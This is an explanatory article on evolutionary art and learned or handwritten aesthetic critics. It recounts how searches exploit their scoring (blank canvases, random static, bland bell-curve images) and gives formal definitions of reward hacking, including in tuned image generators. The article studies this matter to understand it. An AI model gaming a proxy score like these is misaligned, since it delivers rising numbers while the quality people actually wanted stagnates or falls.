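# Evolving images against automated critics, and what it shows about reward hacking

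## How a search algorithm and a critic make images together

A search algorithm evolves images by producing candidates, getting a score for each from a program called the critic, and using the scores to decide what to try next. Researchers in computer art began building such systems in the early 1990s, and developers of text-to-image generators now use a similar loop when they tune a model on automated scores. In both settings, the search has repeatedly produced images that score very well but that nobody wanted. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls.

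### Breeding pictures by hand

In the first version of this loop, a person acted as the critic. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins published *The Blind Watchmaker*, along with a program that draws branching stick figures he called biomorphs. Bullock (2006) describes how the user picks one of nine drawings, the program replaces the set with nine random variants of the chosen one, and over many rounds the drawings come to reflect the user's taste.

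Nine whole numbers, called genes, completely describe a biomorph. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) explain how the genes produce the figure in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of a small set of lines, and the ninth sets the number of levels in the branching figure. The program draws a vertical stroke, then two more from its tip, one to each side, then two from each of those tips, and so on until it reaches that number of levels. If the ninth gene is 4, the figure has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 strokes. Every biomorph has left-right symmetry. A mutation raises or lowers one gene by one, so each figure has 18 possible one-step mutants.

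A fixed set of genes limits what can appear. Dawkins recalls on the Watchmaker Suite website that he later enlarged his set to 16, partly to get segmented bodies like a centipede's. In 1991 Karl Sims, at the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines, removed this limit by using mathematical formulas as the genetic material. Each formula computes a colour for every pixel, and because mutation can lengthen a formula, the range of possible images can keep growing. Users chose from a grid of images on a screen, often for 10 to 40 generations before something interesting emerged. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes a public version with an arc of 16 screens. Visitors stood on sensors in front of the pictures they wanted to keep, and the computer replaced the rest with offspring of the survivors. Picking one of 16 images five times selects one of 16⁵, or 1,048,576, possible paths.

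In interactive evolution, a person acts as the critic, which limits the search. The population can be no larger than a screen can show, and Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, put the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations before fatigue ends the session. Machado and Romero, in *On Evolutionary Computer-Generated Art*, add that people score inconsistently and tend to favour whatever is new. They also wanted to replace the user because a system that relies on human judgement does not address the problem of building a program capable of aesthetic judgement. Automated critics also allow much longer runs. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images with image classifiers as critics, some runs lasted 20,000 generations.

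### The loop without the person

With a program doing the scoring, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Encode: write down a population of random genomes, say a hundred of them, each a description of one image.
2. Render: turn every genome into a picture.
3. Score: let the critic assign each picture a number, its fitness.
4. Select: choose parents, favouring high fitness. In a common scheme, tournament selection, the algorithm draws five individuals at random and makes the fittest of them a parent.
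5. Vary: copy the parents' genomes, sometimes splicing two together, and make small random changes.
6. Repeat with the offspring as the new population.

The loop's only information about what a good picture looks like is the single number the critic assigns at step 3. Mutation changes images at random, and selection tends to keep any change that raises that number, whether the picture improved or the critic made a mistake. A person judging the images would reject a ridiculous one however it came about, but the automated loop can do so only if the critic happens to score it low.

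### What the search mutates

The simplest encoding is a list of pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues stored small greyscale images as 28 × 28 = 784 numbers and larger colour images as 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. They started with random values and gave each number a 10% chance of changing per mutation, halving that chance every 1,000 generations. Each number controls only one pixel, or one colour component of a pixel, so the search must get many separate numbers right to draw even a straight line. The resulting images typically look like television static.

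Sims's formulas, by contrast, can be laid out as trees, called expression trees, with operations at the branching points and coordinates or constants at the tips. Machado and Romero give the example *f*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*) / 2. Division is at the top of this tree. One of its branches is the constant 2, and the other is an addition with *x* and *y* below it. In the table below, *x* runs from 0 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, *y* runs from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The fourth column gives the brightness of five pixels, and the fifth gives their brightness after a mutation changes the plus sign to a multiplication sign.

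| Pixel | *x* | *y* | (*x* + *y*) / 2 | (*x* × *y*) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original formula produces a smooth ramp from a black corner to a white one, with equal greys along diagonals. The mutant's top and left edges are black, and it gets no brighter than mid-grey. Changing one symbol changed every pixel except the top-left corner. Other mutations in Sims's system adjusted a constant, wrapped a formula in a new function, or replaced part of it with a random expression. Two parents could also swap branches. For colour, the formula returns three numbers per pixel instead of one.

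Like an expression tree, a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, but its parts form a network. Stanley's *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* models CPPNs on the chemical gradients that lay out an embryo's body. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies one simple function to the total. The choice of functions strongly affects the image's pattern. A bell-shaped curve such as *e*^(−*x*²) gives 0.37 at *x* = −1, 1 at *x* = 0 and 0.37 again at *x* = 1, so anything computed from it alone has matching left and right halves. A sine wave repeats, which produces stripes or segments. Feeding the bell curve into the sine produces stripes that mirror each other about the middle. Evolution starts from networks with no intermediate nodes and adds them over the generations, so simple, regular images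 come first.

The encoding therefore affects which images the critic is likely to score. Machado and Romero note that their expression-based system, NEvAr, can in theory produce any image, but in practice tends towards abstract images that look computer-generated. Martin and colleagues measured a similar bias in biomorphs by listing all 46,118,408 genomes within a limited range of gene values. Random mutation produced some shapes many orders of magnitude more often than others, and the frequent shapes were simple. In their simulations, a moderately fit shape that appeared often could take over a population ahead of a fitter but rarer one. So when a search ends on a strange image, the encoding may be part of the reason, along with the critic's scoring.

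### Climbing the score

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score from the critic for each image. How the critic produces the score doesn't matter, so a person, a formula or a neural network can fill the role. Because the score is the only guidance, the search takes a great many trials, most of them wasted.

When the critic is a neural network and its inner workings are available, there is a more direct route. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's weights during training, can just as well compute how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Those responses together form the gradient, and the search moves every pixel in the direction that raises the score. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule in one line:

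*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*f*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image, *f* the score and *η* a small step size; the network's weights stay frozen. For example, a toy critic might score two pixels, *a* and *b*, as 2*a* − *b*. Its gradient is (2, −1), so with *η* = 0.1 the rule raises *a* by 0.2 and lowers *b* by 0.1, which adds 0.5 to the score without trial and error. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradient ascent to generate the image that maximises a classifier's score for a given class, to see what the network had learned about that class. The method fails where no gradient exists, as when the critic is a museum visitor.

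Both of these methods work on individual images, but a critic can also be used to train the generator that makes them. Most work of this kind uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching a text prompt remains. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) had such a model produce images, scored them, and adjusted the model's weights to make the steps behind high-scoring images more likely. Like evolution, their method treats the critic as a black box, though other methods send the critic's gradient back into the generator. When evolution exploits a flaw in the critic, it may spoil one picture, but when training exploits one, the effects can appear in pictures for prompts that weren't used in training. Black and colleagues trained on as many as 398 prompts at once and showed that the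 learned changes carried over to new ones.

### Critics, proxies and the definition of reward hacking

The critics in these loops range from one-line formulas to large neural networks. A formula may measure the size of the image file after JPEG compression, or the areas and boundaries of the coloured regions. A classifier's score is its confidence that the picture shows a particular thing, such as a starfish. Black and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. They also captioned each image with a vision-language model, a network that can describe pictures in words, and scored how closely the caption matched the prompt. Text-recognition software can check whether the words a prompt asks for are legible. The critic can also change during the search. In *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, Soderlund and Blair retrained their critic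 every round to tell real images from evolved ones.

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proxies used to tune generators by how they fall short. Rule-based scores, such as text recognition, cover only one attribute of the picture. Models of human preference score the whole picture but are accurate only for images like those they were trained on.

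For the point at which an imperfect proxy becomes a hacked one, there is a precise criterion from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. It comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever rule produces the behaviour; for images, the policy is the generator. Write *R* for the true reward, meaning the quality people want, and *P* for the proxy. Let *J*(*π*, *R*) be the average true reward of what policy *π* produces, and let *π*₀ be the base policy, the one in place before optimisation starts. To count as a proxy at all, *P* must correlate with *R* on the output of the base policy:

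E[ (*P* − *J*(*π*₀, *P*)) / *σ*ₚ × (*R* − *J*(*π*₀, *R*)) / *σ*ᵣ ] = *r*, with *r* > 0

where E is the average over that output, and *σ*ₚ and *σ*ᵣ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The proxy is hackable if

*J*(*π*, *R*) < *J*(*π*₀, *R*) for some *π* that maximises *J*(*π*, *P*).

In words, a policy that is optimal for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. Training seldom reaches an exact optimum, so Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs whenever a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy.

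The correlation requirement excludes proxies nobody would choose, such as the negative of the true reward. The base policy also sets a threshold, because someone whose optimised system does worse than the original might as well have kept the original. In a traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues used average vehicle speed as the proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic sped up while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

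Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier, much stricter definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proved that this almost never holds over all possible random policies. The exceptions are a constant reward and, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, a proxy that matches the true reward up to scaling. Practically every image critic is hackable by that standard, so it does not help anyone choose between two of them.

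He and colleagues apply the newer condition to image generators. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a storefront with the word "GARDO" written on it, and the proxy is a text-recognition score. Among the untuned generator's pictures, those with readable lettering presumably tend to answer the prompt better, so the score is a reasonable proxy. After tuning on that score alone, the generator produced noisy, unrealistic storefronts with blurred backgrounds. The condition compares average ratings, so a single ugly storefront can't show whether the tuning is reward hacking. Suppose people had rated the original pictures 7 out of 10 on average. The tuning is reward hacking in the formal sense if they rate the tuned pictures 5 on average, but not if they rate them 7.5, even if a better critic could have led to 9.

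The definition fits evolution less neatly. When a run starts from random static, hardly any result could be worse, so even an absurd winning image doesn't cross the threshold. The correlation requirement is also hard to apply, because a critic's scores may track quality closely on photographs but not at all on static. The looser sense of reward hacking is more useful for these runs, because the score climbs from near zero to near certainty while the picture gets no better.

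## Handwritten formulas for beauty

The simplest automated critic is a formula written before the search begins and never changed. It needs no training data, it runs quickly, and anyone can read it to see what it rewards. The idea is older than computer art. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed measuring beauty as order divided by complexity. Evolutionary artists later bred images against formulas of this kind, knowing that the search might exploit a formula's flaws. *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, by Machado, Romero and Manaris, describes evolutionary algorithms as "prone by nature to explore the shortcomings of the fitness function".

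### Complex to look at, easy to process

Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso, who built NEvAr, believed that people enjoy images that are visually complex but easy for the brain to process. A fractal, for instance, is full of detail, yet its parts resemble the whole. Machado and Cardoso, in *All the Truth About NEvAr*, estimate both qualities by compressing the image and seeing how badly it goes:

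complexity = error / compression ratio

The error is the root mean square difference between the pixels of the original and the compressed copy, and the ratio is the original file size divided by the compressed file size. If compression shrinks a file to a tenth of its size with an error of 5, the complexity is 0.5.

Compressing with JPEG gives the image complexity, *IC*. Fractal compression, which stores parts of a picture as shrunken copies of other parts, gives the processing complexity. Because seeing takes time, Machado and Cardoso compute the second quantity twice, once coarsely (*PC*₀) and once with one more level of detail allowed (*PC*₁). They wanted the two to be close, so that an image stays easy to process as the viewer takes in more of it. The full formula is

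value = *IC*ᵃ / [ (*PC*₁ × *PC*₀)ᵇ × ((*PC*₁ − *PC*₀) / *PC*₁)ᶜ ]

and they set *a*, *b* and *c* to 1, 0.4 and 0.2. Their published measurements for two NEvAr images show how it behaves.

| | Image 9 | Image 14 |
|---|---|---|
| *IC* | 2.399 | 11.518 |
| *PC*₁ | 3.413 | 71.164 |
| *PC*₀ | 2.200 | 21.835 |
| (*PC*₁ × *PC*₀) to the power 0.4 | 2.24 | 18.90 |
| ((*PC*₁ − *PC*₀) / *PC*₁) to the power 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
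| Value | 1.32 | 0.66 |

Image 14 is almost five times as complex as image 9 by the JPEG estimate, but it is so much harder to compress fractally that it gets half the score. Machado and Cardoso describe image 9 as having fluid, organic forms.

The last factor makes the formula divide by zero when a picture is so simple that the fractal coder never uses the extra level, because the two fractal encodings are then identical and *PC*₁ equals *PC*₀. In a flat grey image, both compressors reproduce every pixel exactly, so all three estimates are zero and the expression becomes 0/0.

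Pictures near that point matter more to a search, because they get real and very large scores. An almost blank picture might have an *IC* of 0.01 and both processing estimates close to 0.0001. Before the last factor is applied, the formula gives it 0.01 divided by 0.00063, or about 16, which is twelve times the score of image 9.

For evolution, Machado and Cardoso therefore put a limit on each term. In the version that Machado and colleagues print, the user chooses three constants, α, β and γ:

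value = min(α, *IC*)ᵃ / [ max(β, *PC*₁ × *PC*₀)ᵇ × max(γ, (*PC*₁ − *PC*₀) / *PC*₁)ᶜ ]

With β at 4, the almost blank picture's score drops from 16 to less than 0.01. The next table shows the effect of γ when it is set to 0.01. The first column gives the relative gap between the two processing estimates, and the others give the value of the last factor, which multiplies the score.

| Relative gap | No limit | γ = 0.01 |
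|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 2.51 |
| 0 | division by zero | 2.51 |

The limits also cap the total score. If α is 10, no image can score above 10 / (4^0.4 × 0.01^0.2), or about 14.4. A flat image now scores zero because its *IC* is zero, but the programmer still has to define the relative gap for when both of its parts are zero.

So the limits stop the score from exploding and keep the blank image from winning. Below the ceiling, any feature that JPEG handles badly and fractal compression handles well still raises the score, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. All images that pass the three limits tie for first place.

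Machado and Cardoso had themselves found a weakness in the error measure. Two pictures made of black and white stripes one pixel wide, one starting with black and the other with white, look the same to the eye, yet the root mean square difference between them is as large as it can be. They stopped using that measure to compare images with each other but kept it in both *IC* and *PC*. They called the estimates rough and did not think the formula could fully judge an image's aesthetic value.

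Even so, the results with the formula "widely exceeded" their expectations. When they assigned fitness at random, the population converged to blank images or noise. Machado and colleagues later described the formula's output as a wide set of imagery "with arguable aesthetic merit". Machado and Cardoso's complexity estimates had also scored above the human average on Maitland Graves's Design Judgment Test, a psychological test of how people respond to principles of visual order.

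This success may not extend to colour images or longer searches. The system worked only in greyscale, and Machado recalls in *Expressions, Assemblages and Grammars* that the team could not get colour images that satisfied them from this approach. The searches were also small. The run that Machado and Cardoso show in most detail reached its best image in generation 27, with a population of 20 or 40, so the critic had scored at most about 1,100 pictures by then. A longer search might find flaws in the critic that this one missed.

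### The bell curve of colour changes

The mathematician William Ralph based his formula on paintings rather than a theory of perception. He analysed hundreds of works of fine art and found that in many of them, the sizes of the colour changes from place to place follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Evolutionary Image Synthesis Using a Model of Aesthetics*, by Ross, Ralph and Zong, turns this finding into a score in three steps.

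1. At each pixel, measure how much red, green and blue change between diagonal neighbours, and combine the three into one number, *S*. The viewer's response is taken to be *R* = log(*S* / 2), since the nervous system reacts roughly logarithmically to stimuli. Pixels with no change drop out.
2. Find the bell curve that matches the responses, giving larger responses more weight. Its mean is *μ* = Σ*R*² / Σ*R*, and its variance is *σ*² = Σ*R*(*R* − *μ*)² / Σ*R*.
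3. Sort the responses into narrow bins and compute the deviation from normality, DFN = 1000 Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the observed share of responses in bin *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share the bell curve predicts.

A DFN of 0 is a perfect fit. With only two bins, a predicted split of 50 to 50 and an observed split of 60 to 40 would give a DFN of about 20, using natural logarithms. Ross and colleagues report a DFN of 129 for one chaotic image and more than 1,400 for a bland one that evolved without the test.

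The DFN depends on how well the curve fits, not on where it sits or how wide it is, so a picture whose colours hardly vary can fit as well as a Cézanne. When Ross and colleagues used the DFN as the only critic, evolution produced pictures that scored excellently but were "inevitably bland and boring", drawn from a narrow range of colours. This is reward hacking in the loose sense, because the formula rewards a property that many good paintings share but plenty of dull pictures also have.

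To get better pictures, Ross and colleagues added targets for the mean and standard deviation of the bell curve and asked for a palette close to that of a chosen image, such as a Monet. They kept these scores separate instead of adding them up, which is a form of multi-objective selection. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted up to 50 generations. They conservatively judged about 10% of the results from runs with well-chosen settings visually interesting, though they were judging their own system. Pictures evolved without the bell curve were rarely appealing. They also found some images with unusually poor scores fascinating.

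One experiment used the Union Jack as the colour target. A palette of three flat colours makes a smooth spread of colour changes harder to achieve. In one result, the search had put a smoke effect between a red band and a yellow one, which lowered the DFN. Ross and colleagues counted this image among their most surprising results. The same search process had produced the bland pictures, but people happened to like this one.

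The critic also scored much smaller pictures than the viewer saw. To save time, the program rendered candidates at about 126 by 98 pixels during the search and enlarged the winners to 1,260 by 980, so the critic never scored most of the detail in the finished work. Ross and colleagues note that the extra detail changes the DFN. They measured the DFN of 6.4 reported for one winner on a version they had blurred to approximate the small one.

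### Symmetry and balance

An even simpler formula measures symmetry as the share of pixels whose brightness roughly matches that of their mirror image. A blank canvas gets a perfect score. In *Evolving Art using Measures for Symmetry, Compositional Balance and Liveliness*, den Heijer foresaw this and multiplied symmetry by the entropy of the pixel brightnesses, a measure of how widely they vary. A blank canvas has zero entropy, so it then scores zero. With this change, ten runs gave varied pictures with perfect or nearly perfect left-right symmetry. He thought some looked simplistic. A second version, which gave its highest score to 80% symmetry, produced pictures that were symmetrical overall but not in their details.

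His formula for balance did less well. Designers call a picture balanced when its two sides carry equal visual weight, even if they look different. Den Heijer approximated this by comparing 12 colour statistics, such as average hue and the spread of brightness, between the left and right halves. He again multiplied the result by entropy, which dealt with the blank images he had expected, but many of the winners were simply symmetrical. A mirrored picture has identical statistics on both sides, and den Heijer suspected that his system could produce one more easily than a balanced but asymmetrical picture. He proposed a penalty for too much symmetry as the next step.

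### Four formulas judge each other's pictures

Each formula has its own easy solutions, so the choice of formula should be visible in the pictures. Den Heijer and Eiben tested this in 2010 in *Comparing aesthetic measures for evolutionary art* by running one evolutionary system with four critics and changing nothing else. The critics were Machado and Cardoso's ratio, Ralph's bell curve, a measure based on fractal dimension, and the plain average of those three.

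Fractal dimension measures how quickly detail accumulates at finer scales. Cover a shape with a grid of boxes and count the boxes it touches, then halve the box size and count again. For a smooth line the count doubles (2¹), so the dimension is 1. For a filled area it quadruples (2²), which gives 2. A ragged coastline falls in between. Earlier experiments had found that people prefer fractal images with a dimension around 1.35, where the count grows by a factor of 2^1.35, or about 2.5. Den Heijer and Eiben gave an image of dimension *d* the score

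max(0, 1 − |1.35 − *d*|)

and say that only dimensions between 1.1 and 1.6 score above zero. The formula as printed doesn't do that: it gives 0.55 to an image of dimension 1.8. To reach zero at 1.1 and 1.6, the difference has to be multiplied by four, so the program probably used a steeper version.

Each critic guided ten runs of ten generations with a population of 200. The ratio produced simply structured pictures with a 1960s pop-art look. They slightly favoured primary colours, a tendency den Heijer and Eiben suspected came from JPEG. The bell curve produced abstract textures with a distinctive progression of colour. Under the fractal critic, evolution relied on the system's built-in functions for drawing Mandelbrot and Julia sets, which are fractals. The averaged critic produced pictures much like those from the bell curve. Text-to-image generators tuned on reward models can also drift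 into a recognisable look, which is often oversaturated.

Den Heijer and Eiben attribute all the differences in style to the critics, because nothing else varied between the runs. But the encoding also affected how each style looked. Their pictures from the ratio differed from those Machado and Cardoso had published, which they attribute to using a different set of functions and way of colouring.

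They then took the five fittest images from each run, fifty per critic, and scored them with all four formulas. The table gives the averages.

| Evolved for | Scored by ratio | Scored by bell curve | Scored by fractal dimension | Scored by average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Bell curve | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
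| Average of three | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

On each of the three basic formulas, the highest scores went to images evolved for that formula. Images evolved for the bell-curve formula scored only about a third as high on the ratio formula as images evolved for the ratio, and images evolved for any other formula scored zero on the fractal formula. A high score on one formula is therefore a poor guide to an image's score on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all measure beauty in general. However, Den Heijer and Eiben did not include random images for comparison, so it is unclear whether a score like 0.035 is better than chance.

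Images evolved for the averaged critic scored 0.081 on that critic, while images evolved for the bell curve alone scored 0.199 on it. The bell curve produces larger scores than the other two formulas, so it dominates the average, and the quickest way to a high average is to ignore the other two. Ten generations is a short search and the scores varied widely, so a longer run might have closed the gap, but the bell curve would still have dominated the average.

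### Testing the formulas against people's taste

None of these experiments asked outsiders what they thought of the pictures, but Atkins, Klapaukh and colleagues surveyed 100 people for *Evolution of aesthetically pleasing images without human-in-the-loop* (2010). They evolved images with four versions of the complexity ratio, using either JPEG or entropy to measure image complexity and either fractal compression or run-length encoding, which shortens runs of identical values, to measure processing complexity. The survey found that all four versions could produce pleasing images. That supports Machado and Cardoso's own verdict on their greyscale pictures, though a formula can produce some pleasing images and still give its top score to a dull one.

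Another way to test a formula is to compare its scores with ratings an artist has already given the same pictures. *The Enigma of Complexity* (McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and Lomas, 2021) did this with 1,774 computer-grown forms, which the artist Andy Lomas had scored from 0 to 10, and with 53 line drawings scored by their artist. The table shows correlations with the artists' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

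| Measure | Lomas's forms | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG complexity | 0.873 | 0.267 |
| Number of contour lines | 0.537 | 0.565 |
| Closeness of fractal dimension to 1.35 | −0.389 | −0.457 |

The JPEG measure here is only the numerator of Machado and Cardoso's ratio, so the result doesn't test the whole formula. It agreed closely with Lomas's ratings and hardly at all with the other artist's. Some of the agreement with Lomas may be easy to achieve, because he used 0 both for forms that had failed to grow and for forms he hadn't rated. The fractal critic did worse than chance on both sets, giving lower marks to pictures nearer the supposedly ideal dimension. The experiments that found people prefer a dimension of 1.35 used fractal images, and Lomas's forms, although intricate, do not repeat themselves at different scales.

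McCormack and colleagues conclude that complexity measures can help an artist filter or rank candidates but are "insufficient as fully autonomous fitness measures". Their figures support the first claim. They base the second on psychology, which suggests that people's judgements depend on much besides the object itself, and they didn't run a search against the measures. The correlation of 0.873 comes from pictures that Lomas's own choices had shaped, so it doesn't show what would happen if evolution pushed the JPEG score as high as it would go. *Evolving Art*, an overview of the field, similarly argues that counterexamples easily show that the conditions in such formulas are neither necessary nor sufficient for beauty, but that some aesthetic principles can be partly formalised and used.

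Even if a formula closely matches an artist's taste, it is unclear whose taste it should follow. In a later online survey, 201 people compared pairs of pictures from the same collections, and the correlation between Lomas's scores and how much the public liked his forms was 0.025.

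## Critics that learn taste from people's choices

To score images with a formula, someone has to decide in advance what makes an image good. In the early 1990s, researchers tried to avoid this by recording which images a person picked during interactive evolution, training a neural network to predict those picks, and then using its predictions in place of the person's choices.

Researchers usually test such a critic on held-out images, which the person has judged but the critic has not trained on. This measures how well the critic judges images like those it learned from. A search is a harder test, because it produces new images and keeps only those with the highest scores. Suppose one image in every 1,000 is worthless but gets top marks from the critic. A test on 350 held-out images has a 70% chance of including no such image. A search that scores 50,000 images would find about 50 of them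 even if it produced images at random, and it would then breed new images from them.

### The first attempt

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, set out to learn a user's preferences from interactive sessions and then evolve similar images without the user. They tried five network architectures. Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, explain that the images the user selected in each generation served as positive examples, and that the network took every pixel as input.

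Machado and colleagues report that the best network had an error of 0.20 on test images. Random scores, drawn in the same proportions as in the training data, had an error of 0.24. Those scores ignore the picture, so the network had learned very little that carried over to new images.

Even this small lead may overstate the network's performance. Machado and colleagues don't specify the type of error. If it is a root mean square error, and the test scores vary as much as the training scores, then giving every image the average score would produce an error of 0.24 / √2, or about 0.17, which is lower than the network's.

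Baluja and colleagues reported both successes and shortcomings, and Norton and colleagues describe the success as minimal. One problem was that the network had a huge number of inputs and few examples to learn from. Twenty generations of 16 images would provide 320 examples, while even a 28 × 28 greyscale image would give the network 784 inputs. The critic did little better than guessing, which left the search with hardly any signal to follow, so poor images are not good evidence of reward hacking.

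### Inconsistent labels and missing images

One of two problems Machado and colleagues identified with the training data is that people's evaluations are inconsistent. Users compare an image only with the others on the screen, so the same image might be chosen in generation 2 and rejected in generation 20. The network can therefore receive opposite labels for nearly identical pictures.

The other problem is that the training images come from the few paths users happened to follow, and an expression-based system can produce vastly more images. The training data provides no evidence about the rest, but the network still scores every image.

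A test on held-out images tends to expose inconsistent labels, because they lower the accuracy. But it can easily miss poor coverage, because the held-out images usually come from the same sessions as the training images and have the same gaps.

Machado and colleagues add that even a network that reproduced the user's evaluations would probably lead evolution back to images like those the user had already bred. Such a critic could save the user some work but would be unlikely to find anything new.

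### Fitting formulas to each user

In *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* (2012), Ekárt, Joó and colleagues chose among existing formulas to match each user, rather than training a network. In their web program, evo::art, 137 people completed 498 sessions. Each session began with 16 random greyscale images, from which the user picked the best two. The next generation contained those two, 13 of their offspring and one new random image. After at least 25 generations, the user could hand over to the program. It identified the two formulas that best fitted the user's choices, evolved images for 16 generations from a new random start, and presented the winner for the user to rate from 1 to 5.

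To find the best pair of formulas, the program counted how often the user's new picks passed a comparison with the previous ones. A pick failed if an earlier pick was at least as good on both formulas and better on one. For example, a pick scoring 0.5 and 0.9 passed against one scoring 0.4 and 1 because it was better on the first formula. Users' picks passed at least 79% of the time on their best pair, which Ekárt and colleagues considered consistent.

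However, this test is lenient. If the two formulas vary independently, an image picked at random would pass against both previous picks about 61% of the time, and choosing the best of six pairs raises that figure. For one user, every pair passed in 18 to 21 of 26 generations, so the choices barely distinguished the pairs.

Very few users were really satisfied with the automatic images, often because of one of the 16 basic patterns Evo::art used to build them. That pattern, called *g*, was random static. The table compares *g*'s scores with the best score of any other pattern.

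| Formula | What raises the score | Static | Best of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Brightness changes that follow a normal distribution | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Compression | An image that compresses badly, from an expression that compresses well | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Entropy and length | Widely varied brightness, from a short expression | 7.07 | 7.88 |
| Evenness | Quarters of the image as varied as the whole | 1.00 | 1.00 |

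Static scored highest, or tied for highest, on three of the four formulas and came fourth on the other. It hardly compresses, every quarter of it is as varied as the whole, and the program can write it with one symbol, *g*. Whichever pair the program chose for a user, adding *g* was an easy way to score well. *g* occurred 320 times in the automatic images and in only 40 of the images that users had evolved. It dominated 64.5% of the automatic images that users disliked.

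The users' choices included evidence against static, but the fitting method didn't use it because it compared each pick with earlier picks, not with the images the user had rejected. As Ekárt and colleagues point out, someone could avoid static every time and still appear to follow a pair of formulas that scored static highly.

Ekárt and colleagues then removed *g* and ran 24 more sessions. One user did not like the image at all, five did not like it much, ten were neutral, seven somewhat liked it and one liked it a lot, for an average of about 3.1 out of 5. Removing the exploit got rid of most of the dislike but left users roughly neutral. This fits the researchers' other explanation, that the formulas did not fully capture what people were choosing.

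Two sessions from the main study failed for different reasons. In one, the user disliked an automatic image that scored higher than their own favourite on both of the chosen formulas, so the critic was wrong. In the other, the user disliked an automatic image that scored lower than their favourite on both formulas. The critic ranked those two images correctly, but the search failed to find a better one.

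### A network trained on one artist's scores

An experienced artist can give more consistent labels than a crowd of visitors. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (McCormack and Lomas, 2020) used Lomas's collection of 1,774 scored forms, which he had also sorted into categories such as "brain", "worms" and "mess". When he sorted 100 of them again without seeing his original labels, 97% of the new labels matched.

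McCormack and Lomas also started from a much better network, ResNet-50, which had already learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million photographs, so they only needed to retrain its final layers. They used 1,421 of the forms for training and held out 353. One version of the network put 87.0% of the held-out forms in the right category. Another predicted Lomas's scores with a root mean square error of 0.716 points out of 10. Some of these predictions were easy, since about one in seven images in the full collection was empty and had a score of 0.

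The category network correctly classified more than 97% of the half of the images where it was most confident, but only 67.6% of the least confident quarter. People also found many of those images hard to categorise. McCormack and Lomas suspect that the most interesting forms often appear where one type of growth turns into another, so the network may be least accurate on the forms that interest the artist most.

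McCormack and Lomas left the final choice to the artist and used the networks to sort candidates and suggest where to search. One of these networks predicts a form's category from its 12 growth parameters, before the computer spends time growing it. It was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the method Lomas had used before. They suggest that a network could also serve as the fitness function for evolution, but they didn't test one as the only selector. Their results show high accuracy on held-out images, but they don't show how the remaining errors would affect a search.

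By 2026, an AI system could predict a person's taste in images better than other people could. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), 30 participants tried to predict each other's ratings of 45 images, after seeing the other person's ratings of 255 different images and a summary of an interview about their taste. The AI system's predictions were more accurate in this test, which also used held-out images.

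### A rising score that viewers didn't notice

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, let a critic called NIMA select images by itself. NIMA had been trained on more than 250,000 photographs rated by hobby photographers. A generator trained on 81,444 artworks turned lists of 100 numbers into images, and evolution changed the numbers.

With a population of 15, the average NIMA score rose over 25 generations and then levelled off. Hall and Yaman showed 31 people ten of the best images, each beside a random image from the same generator. The viewers preferred the evolved image 49% of the time, no better than chance. When five people instead of NIMA scored the images during evolution, the figure was 60%. The images evolved for NIMA had become blurrier, with less distinct shapes.

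In a second, more direct test of the score, Hall and Yaman took 20 random images and changed each one over 100 steps, keeping a change only if it raised the NIMA score. Viewers preferred the new version 51% of the time on average, but this figure varied widely between images. It was 77% for one image and 10% for another.

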